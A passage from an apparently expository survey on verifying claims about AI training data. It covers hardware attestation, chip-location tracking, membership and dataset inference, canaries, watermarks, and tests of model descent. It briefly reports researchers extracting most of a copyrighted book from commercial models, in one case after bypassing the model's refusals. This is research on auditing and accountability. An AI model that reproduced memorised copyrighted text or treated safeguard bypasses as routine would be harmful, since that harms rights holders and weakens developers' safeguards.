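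A signature still proves only who approved the image. The agency may have sold rights it didn't own, or the licence may permit printing the image but not training on it. Someone has to read the contract to find out. The dataset may also contain text written by another model that was trained on pirated books, and a proof of the developer's own training run does not cover how that other model was trained.

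As with a replay, the company could also prove how it trained one model and then serve another. Customers see only the served model's answers, so they can't check its weights against the commitment. Even an honest company might serve a compressed copy to save money, and the copy's weights would no longer match the commitment.

If the weights are public, anyone can hash them and compare. For a private model, the developer can attach a proof to each answer linking it to the weights, and these proofs have become much faster to generate. In 2024, zkLLM took about 0.39 seconds per token to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Attestable takes 0.019 seconds per token for a model more than twice that size. Signed reports from trusted chips could provide the same link with less computation, if users trust the manufacturer.

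## Signed reports from the hardware

Cryptographic proofs of training take so much computation because the verifier trusts none of the developer's machines. If the verifier trusts the company that made the chips, a chip can do the training at close to normal speed and sign a report, called an attestation, of what it ran.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Attestation relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, built a system for signed training reports on Intel's SGX, a security feature of some server processors. It works roughly like this:

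1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program starts, the chip hashes the code as it loads. This hash is the program's measurement, and changing one line of code would change it.
3. The program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated and encrypted area of memory. The operating system can't read or alter anything inside, even though the developer controls the operating system.
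4. When the program finishes, it passes a hash of its results to the chip, which signs the results and the measurement together.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of a program it has already examined.

The last comparison matters as much as the signature. If the program reads a dataset, trains a model on it and only then asks for a signature, a valid report means that the chip did that work. If the program instead accepts any dataset hash that its user types in, the signature is just as valid but proves almost nothing. Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to read the code first.

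### Signed metadata

In the software industry, "attestation" often means something weaker, a person's or company's signed statement about a file. Tan and colleagues propose using such signed metadata for training claims. A developer would sign its claims and tie them to the model's hash. Before a customer installed the model, a program would check the signature, scan the files for malicious code, and allow, quarantine or block them.

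The signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true, because no hardware monitored the training. But the developer couldn't later deny making the claim, which would help a regulator that wanted to penalise the developer. Tan and colleagues describe planned experiments on their system but have no results yet.

### A training certificate

Laminator's training program reads the data, the settings and a description of the model's structure, trains the model inside the TEE and hashes the finished weights. The chip then signs a training certificate that binds all of these to one another. A hash commitment alone doesn't show that the developer trained on the committed data, but the certificate identifies the data actually used. A company that published the hash of a clean dataset and trained on pirated books would receive a certificate with the hash of the pirated books.

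The program hashes each file while reading it, so the developer can't swap the file between the check and the training. However, the software that runs the program inside the TEE has a setting that lets the program open some files unchecked. A verifier would have to make sure that none of these files could contain undeclared text.

Duddu and colleagues trained six small models this way. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32 percent to the running time, and 0.01 percent or less for the four models that took longest to train. Training an image model with 9.2 million weights took just over five hours, and the certificate added 1.2 seconds. Kaizen, the zero-knowledge system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a network of similar size.

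The comparison understates Laminator's overhead, because the researchers' baseline was training that already ran inside the TEE, on an ordinary processor. Their largest text model had only 2 million weights, and training it took two and a half days. They didn't measure the overhead on AI chips, which developers use to train large models.

A certificate for one training run covers only that run. If the developer started from an existing model, the verifier also needs to know where that model came from. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel that handles this by chaining the reports. The system signs a report for each stage, from preparing the data to releasing the model, and each report includes the hash of the report on that stage's input. A public log keeps the reports, so a verifier can follow a fine-tuned model back to its parent and from there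 to the parent's training data. This is good evidence for a descent claim, as long as every stage ran inside a TEE. The chain can't reveal what a developer did to a dataset before the first report.

Atlas used a newer Intel feature, TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine rather than a single program. In preliminary tests of fine-tuning, it slowed training by less than 8 percent, mostly because writing the records took time. These tests also centred on ordinary processors, and Spoczynski and colleagues list attestation of AI chips as a remaining gap.

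| System | Hardware | What the signed report covers | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Intel SGX | Data, settings and finished weights of one training run | Up to 0.32% more time than unattested training in the TEE |
| Atlas | Intel TDX | Each stage from data preparation to release | Under 8% more training time |
| Attestable Audits | Amazon Nitro | Test scores, and which model gave an answer | 2.2 times the cost of an unprotected processor |

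### Attested searches and attested answers

A TEE can also run programs that inspect the data without training on it. Duddu and colleagues had a TEE calculate the proportions of men and women in a dataset of faces and sign the result, without revealing the faces. They note that the same approach works for any property a Python program can measure.

A person told "no" by Shen and colleagues' lookup service couldn't confirm the answer. If a TEE ran the search on the dataset named in the training certificate, a publisher could check the signature on the "no". The program could also look for near-copies and translations, which a search for matching hashes would miss, but it would still miss any that its comparison method couldn't detect.

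The third system in the table, from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), addresses the risk that a company certifies one model and serves another. A developer sends an encrypted model to a TEE, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions. Neither sees the other's files. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed score with the model's hash. When a customer later asks the model a question, another signed report shows that the answer came from the model with that hash. The system certifies test results rather than training, but a customer could compare the hash with the one on a training certificate.

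Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on an unprotected processor and $0.12 on an AI chip. The TEE run cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip run, mostly because it didn't use an AI chip. The protection roughly doubled the cost. The researchers expect that AI chips with their own TEEs could reduce the total to about five times the cost on an AI chip.

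### From one chip to a thousand

Nvidia's H100 has such a TEE. According to Ansari, its main parts are secret keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, a start-up check that accepts only signed firmware, and signed reports that a protected program on the server's main processor verifies.

But one H100 can't train a large model. In the Olmo run, 1,024 chips each handled part of every batch and constantly exchanged their results. Certifying that run would require a report from every chip and protection for the traffic between them. Otherwise, the developer could feed in the effects of undeclared data through this traffic, and every chip's report that it had run the approved program would still be accurate.

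Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that confidential computing, the industry's term for work inside TEEs, did not yet cover several AI chips working together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari's April 2026 review relies on the same account and did not test newer chips, so it is weak evidence about what the latest ones can do. It does show how much protection a large training run would need beyond that of a single chip.

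Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four groups: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, and speculative. Ansari bases the ratings on other studies rather than on experiments.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Deployable now |
| Attestation with the TEEs already on sale | Near-term |
| Locating chips by software | Near-term |
| Attesting a training job to a regulator's standard | Needs research and development |
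| Counting operations on the chip, securely | Needs research and development |
| Requiring several governments to sign before a run starts | Speculative |

The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power. They could support a claim about how much compute a developer used, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the cheapest way to meter compute and the weakest against a developer that wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If chip makers started now, enough chips would have secure counters some time between 2032 and 2034.

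### Who holds the keys and who holds the chip

Everyone who relies on an attestation trusts the chip maker to certify only genuine chips and to guard its signing keys. Someone who stole those keys could certify chips that don't exist. Google trains its models on chips it designed, so a verifier checking Google's claims would have to trust Google's certificates. Rival governments have a similar problem trusting each other's suppliers. When the attacker is a government, Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because the flaw would affect a whole production run.

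Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that each reader can choose which one to trust. But the secret model and test questions would then be in several places, and a flaw in any one TEE could expose them.

A greater difficulty is that the developer under suspicion may own the building and the chips. Confidential computing suits a customer who rents a machine and doesn't want the cloud company's software to read the customer's data. Researchers with physical access to commercial hardware have obtained forged attestations from it. Ansari, citing the Confidential Computing Consortium, gives the industry's position that these systems are generally not meant to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Ansari also quotes a report in which the research organisation RAND found that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from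 physical attack".

Spoczynski and colleagues exclude physical attacks from what Atlas covers, and Duddu and colleagues rely on the chip's maker to protect its keys. Schnabl and colleagues say that encrypted memory keeps out physical attackers, but this looks too optimistic given the forgeries.

Ansari argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. It should make cheating more expensive than complying for a company, and it should ensure that tampering by a government leaves traces inspectors can find, because even a government couldn't alter thousands of chips one by one. This argument is more convincing for limits built into every chip than for training certificates, since a forger might need the secret key of only one chip to sign a false report. For a large run, a verifier could demand consistent reports from all the chips and physically inspect a random sample.

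A maker can withdraw its trust in a chip or program after someone finds a flaw. That protects future certificates, but a verifier would then have reason to doubt those the same hardware signed earlier. A model trained two years before the discovery might need to be checked again by other means, which is possible only if the developer kept the training record.

Renting chips from a cloud company with no stake in the result would help, because the developer would have no physical access to the chips. Large developers that own their data centres would need additional hardware.

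### Sealed enclosures and guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for cases where the verifier can't trust the chip's owner. A sealed enclosure would hold one or more AI chips, their memory and a small separate computer called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the enclosure would pass through this processor, which could record hashes, count operations and sign the results. If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also be set to destroy the AI chips.

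The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. They could also support exclusion claims by accounting for everything the chips did. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be public so that rival governments can examine it, and want those governments to be able to monitor how the processors are made.

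The same hardware could enforce rules. An owner might have to install a firmware update every three months to keep the chip working, and a training run above some size might need a licence. Either the owner alone or a group of governments could set the rules. Countries that import chips may well refuse hardware that foreigners can switch off, and Ansari thinks better engineering can't remove that objection. Using the processors only to verify claims would avoid enforcement, which is the most controversial part.

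Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. According to Ansari, strong physical protection could take several years, and the published designs don't address how much the chips would slow down if all their traffic passed through another processor.

### Six layers of verification

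Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance with an international agreement, so that verification does not depend on any single device. Each could work alone if fully developed. Their framework is for activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months, so it would not normally detect a short fine-tuning run.

| Layer | What it needs | Baker and colleagues' view of readiness |
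|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Secure start-up, TEEs and tamper-proofing; insecure chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but serious technical and security problems remain |
| Taps on the network between chips | Devices that both sides have examined | Someone must design the taps or find suitable ones, and develop ways to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors, sealed server enclosures and a separate trusted cluster | Technical problems unsolved |
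| Whistleblower programmes | No new hardware | Ready to start, with uncertain results |
| Interviews with staff | No new hardware | Relatively simple, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | No new hardware | Governments already do this, with uncertain results |

The main reason to combine the layers is that they fail in different ways. Even if someone forged an attestation that 1,000 chips had trained on a declared dataset, a network tap might record traffic that didn't fit that job. An engineer who had helped assemble a secret dataset could report it even if every device had failed to detect it. Some taps and sensors could also be added to existing data centres, whereas new security features are available only on new chips.

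Baker and colleagues think cheaters could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. The unsolved problems include checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design, and recognising code or data crafted to pass a partial rerun. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

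### A jointly trusted data centre

Replaying part of a training run on the verifier's machines exposes the developer's data and weights, but if the replay runs on the developer's machines, the verifier can't be sure that they ran the right program. Baker and colleagues therefore call for trusted clusters, which are small groups of chips that both sides can physically secure. Shavit likewise suggested that the two parties agree on a neutral cluster, because zero-knowledge proofs were too slow.

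In such a data centre, the developer and the verifier could inspect the computers before use and guard the building together. The developer would bring encrypted checkpoints and data, and the verifier would choose which parts of the training run to repeat. The computers would have no connection to outside networks. Only an agreed result, such as "the checkpoints match", would leave the building, and both sides would watch while staff erased the rest.

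The cluster could be small. Replaying 60 stretches of the main Olmo run would take about 72,000 chip-hours, which 128 chips could finish in a little over three weeks. If the chips were the same type the developer used, the replay would need a smaller tolerance for hardware differences, or none. A model with ten times as many weights would need a larger cluster or fewer replays.

This arrangement needs no new AI chips and doesn't depend on a manufacturer keeping its keys secret, because both sides guard the machines. They would still have to agree on where to buy the hardware and how to check it for hidden flaws. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as remaining work. A replay on one would also have the same blind spots as any other replay.

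### Locating chips

Governments have so far shown more interest in where chips are than in what they compute. A chip with a secret key can help show its location by signing a reply to a message from a server whose position is known. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

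In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require checks on the location of advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, declarations by companies, and location signals from the chips. Only the location signals would need anything like attestation.

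The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm the account.

The bill is not yet law. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed it and related chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

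On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but Epoch AI estimates that Google's site in Nebraska alone has the computing power of 199,000 H100s.

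Better location records would make it harder to leave chips off the list that compute accounting depends on. They would not help an author or publisher, because neither the bill's three methods nor Nvidia's announcement involves recording what data a chip has processed.

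## What a finished model reveals about its training data

Authors and publishers rarely see a developer's training record, and usually have only the finished model and the texts it may have learned from. Membership inference checks whether a text was in the training data by looking for the traces that training leaves in a model's predictions. Researchers call the texts in the training data "members" and all others "non-members". They often call the tests "attacks" because many researchers study membership inference as a threat to privacy.

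### From a low loss to a likelihood ratio

The simplest test uses the loss, which is the model's average prediction error on a text. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was in that data. Early results on other kinds of model were promising. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise how a classifier responds to its own training data. This method could identify records used to train classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon.

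However, a low loss may only mean that a text is easy to predict. A language model predicts a standard copyright notice well whether or not it trained on that particular copy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) measured this problem on an image model, using 25,000 pictures from its training data and 25,000 it had not trained on. Using the loss to judge whether the model had trained on a picture gave the right answer about 60 percent of the time. But among the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest loss, where the test should have been most reliable, it was right only 48 percent of the time.

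A likelihood-ratio test can help show whether a model was trained on a particular text. The verifier trains reference models that resemble the suspect model, including the text in the training data for half of them. The test then compares how probable the suspect model's loss on the text would be in each group.

Suppose the losses on an article average 2.90 in the models trained on it and 3.00 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed, a loss of 2.88 from the suspect model is about 16 times as likely if it was trained on the article as if it wasn't. A loss of 2.95 would be equally likely in both cases. For the copyright notice, the loss might average 0.50 in both groups, so a low loss would not be evidence that the model was trained on it.

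The test takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in most of their experiments, which was practical because some of their image models took only six minutes to train. Training 256 copies of a frontier language model to settle a copyright dispute would be impractical.

### Why the false positive rate matters most

A test's true positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 books, and a developer trained on 100 of them.

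| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 50% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 0.01% |
| Used books flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Unused books flagged | 990 | 1 |

Test A finds ten times as many of the used books as Test B, but 95 percent of the books it flags were not used, so only Test B would be useful in court. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. At that rate, the loss test found almost none of the training images in their data, while the likelihood-ratio test found 8.4 percent. Overall accuracy hides this difference because it was 59 percent for the loss test and 64 percent for the likelihood-ratio test.

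Many papers instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC roughly measures how much information a test extracts, but it averages over all false positive rates, including ones far too high to support an accusation.

### Test sets that gave away the answer

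In 2023, tests seemed to work on large language models too. One of them, Min-K%, uses only the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probabilities. The paper that introduced it evaluated it on WikiMIA, a test set whose members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter trial in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, applying five tests to the Pythia models with members and non-members both drawn from the same public collection, the Pile. Across models with up to 12 billion weights, no test had an AUC above 0.6 except on program code. On a sample of the whole Pile, the highest AUC for the largest model was 0.558.

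They give two main reasons. First, developers of large models usually train on each text about once, among an enormous number of others, so one text leaves little trace. Second, texts outside the training data share a lot of wording with texts in it. In an average Wikipedia passage outside the training data, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in that data. For program code, the figure was 76.9 percent.

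WikiMIA made the task look easier because its members are older than its non-members. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *LLM Dataset Inference* by replacing the members with older Wikipedia texts that the model had not trained on. Min-K% still separated these from the newer pages with an AUC of 0.7, because it was detecting the age of the texts.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and left the model out altogether. They sorted members from non-members using only the dates and words in the texts, and beat the best published test on all eight test sets they examined. Four of them show how large the gap could be:

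| Test set | False positive rate | Members found by best test on the model | Members found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia events (WikiMIA) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captioned images (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers one month apart | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

Even scientific papers from consecutive months can differ noticeably. Those from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", which came out in March, or a tag used for a conference with a deadline that month. Success on a test set with such differences is no evidence that the tests extract information from a model, though the results don't prove that they extract none.

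### Stronger tests at a larger scale

Weak tests could have caused these failures, since most of the tests used no reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) settled much of this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 language models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and ran the likelihood-ratio test with 128 reference models for each model they tested.

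The test clearly beat guessing, but under ordinary training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it. Repetition made detection easier. When one small model was trained on half as many texts, twice each, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider with less computing power is unlikely to do better than this on similar models.

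In October 2026, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* provided the cleanest measurement so far of a single document's effect on a model. The researchers randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted it into a stage of training for an Olmo model with 1 billion weights. The Allen Institute's run served as a nearly perfect reference because it used the same data in the same order, apart from those documents.

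In 85 percent of pairs of documents new to the model, the document inserted once gained more than its partner. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the main test found only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents, and a refined version found 8.8 percent. If one in 500 candidate documents had been in the training data, more than 99 percent of the documents flagged by the main test would be false positives.

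The test detects some types of text more easily than others. With a threshold set separately for each type, it found 52 percent of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Repetition again made detection easier, with the test finding 14 percent of papers inserted twice, 41 percent of those inserted four times and 79 percent of those inserted eight times. These last figures are rough because each group had only about 100 pairs.

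### Dataset inference

A publisher often wants to know whether a developer used its archive, without needing an answer for each article. Dataset inference tests this by pooling weak signals from many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models, but only when applied to many documents together.

In Maini and colleagues' version, the publisher supplies suspect texts and comparison texts of the same kind that were never public, such as unpublished drafts. A neutral party with access to the model's token probabilities then does the following:

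1. It divides both sets in half and runs many membership tests on the first halves.
2. It finds the combination of test scores that best separates suspect texts from comparison texts.
3. It applies that combination to the second halves and checks whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

Using the second halves prevents the method from mistaking a coincidence in the first halves for a pattern.

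Suppose training shifts each document's score by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, which is far too little to say anything about one document. With *n* suspect documents and *n* comparison documents, the difference between the averages, measured in units of its own standard error, is

z = 0.1 × √(*n* / 2)

With 1,000 documents in each set, z is 2.2, which chance alone would produce about once in 80 tries. With 5,000 in each, z is 5, and the probability falls to about 1 in 3.5 million.

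Maini and colleagues needed about 1,000 passages to detect the training portions of the Pile's different subsets at a significance level of 0.1. Their method produced no false positives when they compared two sets that the model had never seen. But a level of 0.1 is lenient, because it allows a false accusation in one of every ten tests on data the model wasn't trained on.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* also measured how much detection depends on the reference model. The last column of the table gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data, at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

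| Reference | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None, loss only | 0.519 | Not reported |
| Checkpoint from before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| Model retrained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Same run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

With the best reference, the same formula gives about 31 pairs for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. That is still a small archive. But to retrain a commercial model, an outsider needs its data and recipe, which the developer keeps secret.

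### When the comparison texts differ

The z calculation works only if the two sets are comparable. If the developer used neither set, but a difference in topic separates the suspect articles from the comparison articles by 0.1 standard deviations, z is again 2.2 with 1,000 documents and 5 with 5,000, so adding documents makes the false accusation look more certain.

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* that dataset inference can give false positives even in an almost ideal case. They shuffled a single blogger's posts, divided them at random, trained a model on one part and ran dataset inference on two other parts that the model had not seen. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly identified one of the unseen parts as training data, with an apparent chance of error of 0.2 percent or less.

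One likely cause of the false positive is that the researchers took several passages from each post. Twenty-five passages from one post share a topic, so they are not independent evidence, and the usual formula overstates the certainty of the result. A dishonest author could also cause a false positive deliberately by choosing unusual comparison texts.

A model can also appear to have trained on documents it never saw if it trained on similar ones. In the Olmo experiment, the inserted documents were mostly scientific papers, and they improved the model's predictions of other scientific papers. Predictions of the papers left out of the data improved by 0.042 per token on average, while insertion itself added only 0.023. Compared with StackExchange posts, a set of 13 papers that the model had never seen looked like training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

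Zhao and colleagues propose using artificial comparison texts. They train a text generator on part of the suspect material and use it to write new endings for other passages. Because artificial text differs slightly from real text, they train two classifiers to tell real from artificial. One uses only the words, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does clearly better, the extra information must come from the suspect model. They report few false positives. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to images and estimates what share of a collection the developer used.

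Many companies also don't show customers the probabilities these methods need. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) works without these probabilities by fine-tuning the model on part of the suspect collection and observing how its answers to the rest change. The change is larger if the collection was in the original training data. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also needs only the model's answers, but it doesn't work if the developer used less than half of the collection.

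### Why an ordinary test can't prove use

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that better tests would not solve the underlying problem. To convince a judge, a publisher has to show that the test result would be very unlikely if the developer had not used the publisher's article. The relevant false positive rate is therefore how often the test would flag the models this developer might have produced without the article. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without the article, which only the developer could do, at enormous cost.

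Testing other articles on the one existing model doesn't measure the false positive rate for the disputed article. Suppose half of all models trained without the disputed article would still predict it well, but none would predict the other articles well. A trial on 1,000 of those other articles would show no false positives, although the rate for the disputed article is 50 percent.

Comparing a model's predictions on a published text with those on its unpublished drafts can mislead, because other web pages repeat details from the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict "Harry Potter" better, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites all use that name. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the model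 had trained on the novels.

A developer could also challenge the test's credibility. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a scenario in which an auditor presents a positive result in court and the developer responds by showing how often the same test wrongly flags records that only resemble one in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for a single article and a secret model, but less decisive for open models such as Olmo, because an outsider can rebuild much of their training. A positive result can also justify demanding the developer's records, which requires much weaker evidence than a final judgment. For proof, Zhang and colleagues recommend canaries, watermarks and extraction.

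### Canaries

A canary is a random marker that a publisher places in its texts. Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 meaningless strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. It keeps the other 999 private. Later, it ranks all 1,000 strings by a suspect model's loss on each.

If the developer never trained on the published string, the newspaper's random choice has nothing to do with the model. Whatever order the model puts the strings in, each was equally likely to be the one the newspaper published. The chance that the published string ranks first is therefore 1 in 1,000. More generally, the chance that it ranks among the first *k* of *N* strings is at most

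*k* / *N*

The newspaper doesn't need reference models or any assumption about how the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from the newspaper's own draw. If it used separate draws for two groups of pages, the chance of both published strings ranking first by luck would be 1 in a million.

A judge would still need evidence that the draw was honest. Otherwise the newspaper could test the model first and then claim to have published whichever string ranked first. To prevent this suspicion, it could publish a hash commitment to the full list and the chosen string before the developer collects the pages. It would also have to report every test, because if it tested 20 unrelated models, the string would have about a 2 percent chance of ranking first in at least one by accident.

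The string has to be meaningless because people might otherwise notice it and discuss it online, and a model could then learn it without training on the newspaper's pages. The Harry Potter comparison fails for the same reason. Even a true positive doesn't show where the developer got the text, because another site may have copied the page along with its hidden string.

Canaries can't help with works that developers have already collected. They may also fail because a developer that extracts only the visible text of a page will remove them unintentionally. The Olmo results suggest that a canary that appears only once would often go undetected, so a publisher would do better to repeat it on many pages.

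### Watermarks

A data watermark spreads the random marker through the wording of a text. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the software that writes or edits the text uses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which the preference was detectable when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark.

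Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and a model's answers contain 560 green words out of 1,000. If each word were an independent coin toss, the average would be 500 and the chance of at least 560 would be about 1 in 13,000. Real words depend on one another, so it is safer to repeat the count with many other random keys and rank the original key's result among theirs, as in the canary test.

Watermarks suit machine-written text, because adding one means letting software change the wording, which a novelist is unlikely to allow in a book. An AI company could watermark its own model's answers and later test whether a competitor had used them for distillation.

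### Extraction of long passages

A model cannot plausibly reproduce a long, unusual passage word for word by chance. Zhang and colleagues look for long, unpredictable output from a short prompt, because reproducing a stock phrase or a passage mostly contained in the prompt would prove nothing. As with a canary, though, the model may have learned the text from copies or quotations on other websites.

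Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, measured memorisation without generating any text. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50. The product can exceed one half only if those probabilities average almost 99 percent. With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, it exceeded one half for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. The models they tested had memorised little of most books.

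Commercial models are harder to test because companies train them to refuse some requests and may filter their output. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to continue a book from its opening words, and then to keep going. They recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3. They recovered 95.8 percent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its refusals, and 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a company can change its filters at any time.

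These results are much stronger evidence than a membership score, but they are easier to obtain for famous authors, whose books appear in many copies and quotations. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 713 training examples that their test had correctly ranked among the most likely members, and could not extract any of them with a meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of success. A little-known novelist may therefore be unable to extract a book that the developer did use.

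### Tests of descent from another model

A developer may also misstate which earlier model it started from. If both models' weights are public, a verifier can compare them directly. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, whereas two models trained from separate random starting weights should not match weight by weight, even if they learned from the same data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this difference. The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 possible pairs of 21 public models.

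If the suspect model's weights are secret, the order of the parent's training data can serve as a marker of descent. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that relies on models retaining recent training data better than older data, as do the memorisation tests used with replays. Those tests need checkpoints from the suspect run, but this one needs only the finished model's probabilities and the parent's data order.

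The verifier measures how well the suspect model predicts each of the parent's training texts, and checks whether it does better on the later ones. If the parent's developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect model is unrelated, its performance on a text should not depend on when the parent saw that text. Even if both models trained on the same texts, only a descendant should reflect the parent's training order. As with a canary, the verifier can calculate the false positive rate because the accuser, here the parent's developer, made a random choice in advance.

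Even a tiny correlation is strong evidence when there are enough texts. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.02 gives a z-score of about 6.3, which would occur by chance less than one time in a billion. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and Olmo models. For all but six, the chance of such a result from an unrelated model was around 1 in 100 million or less.

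Only someone who has the order of the parent model's training data can run this test, and a developer that never shuffled its data can't use it. Finding that the suspect model descends from the parent also gives little information about what else the suspect's developer added.

Distillation is harder to detect than fine-tuning because the new model may start from its own random weights. Unless the original model's developer watermarked its answers, a verifier may have to rely on similarities in style, which can also arise because both models learned from the same websites.

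### When a test finds nothing

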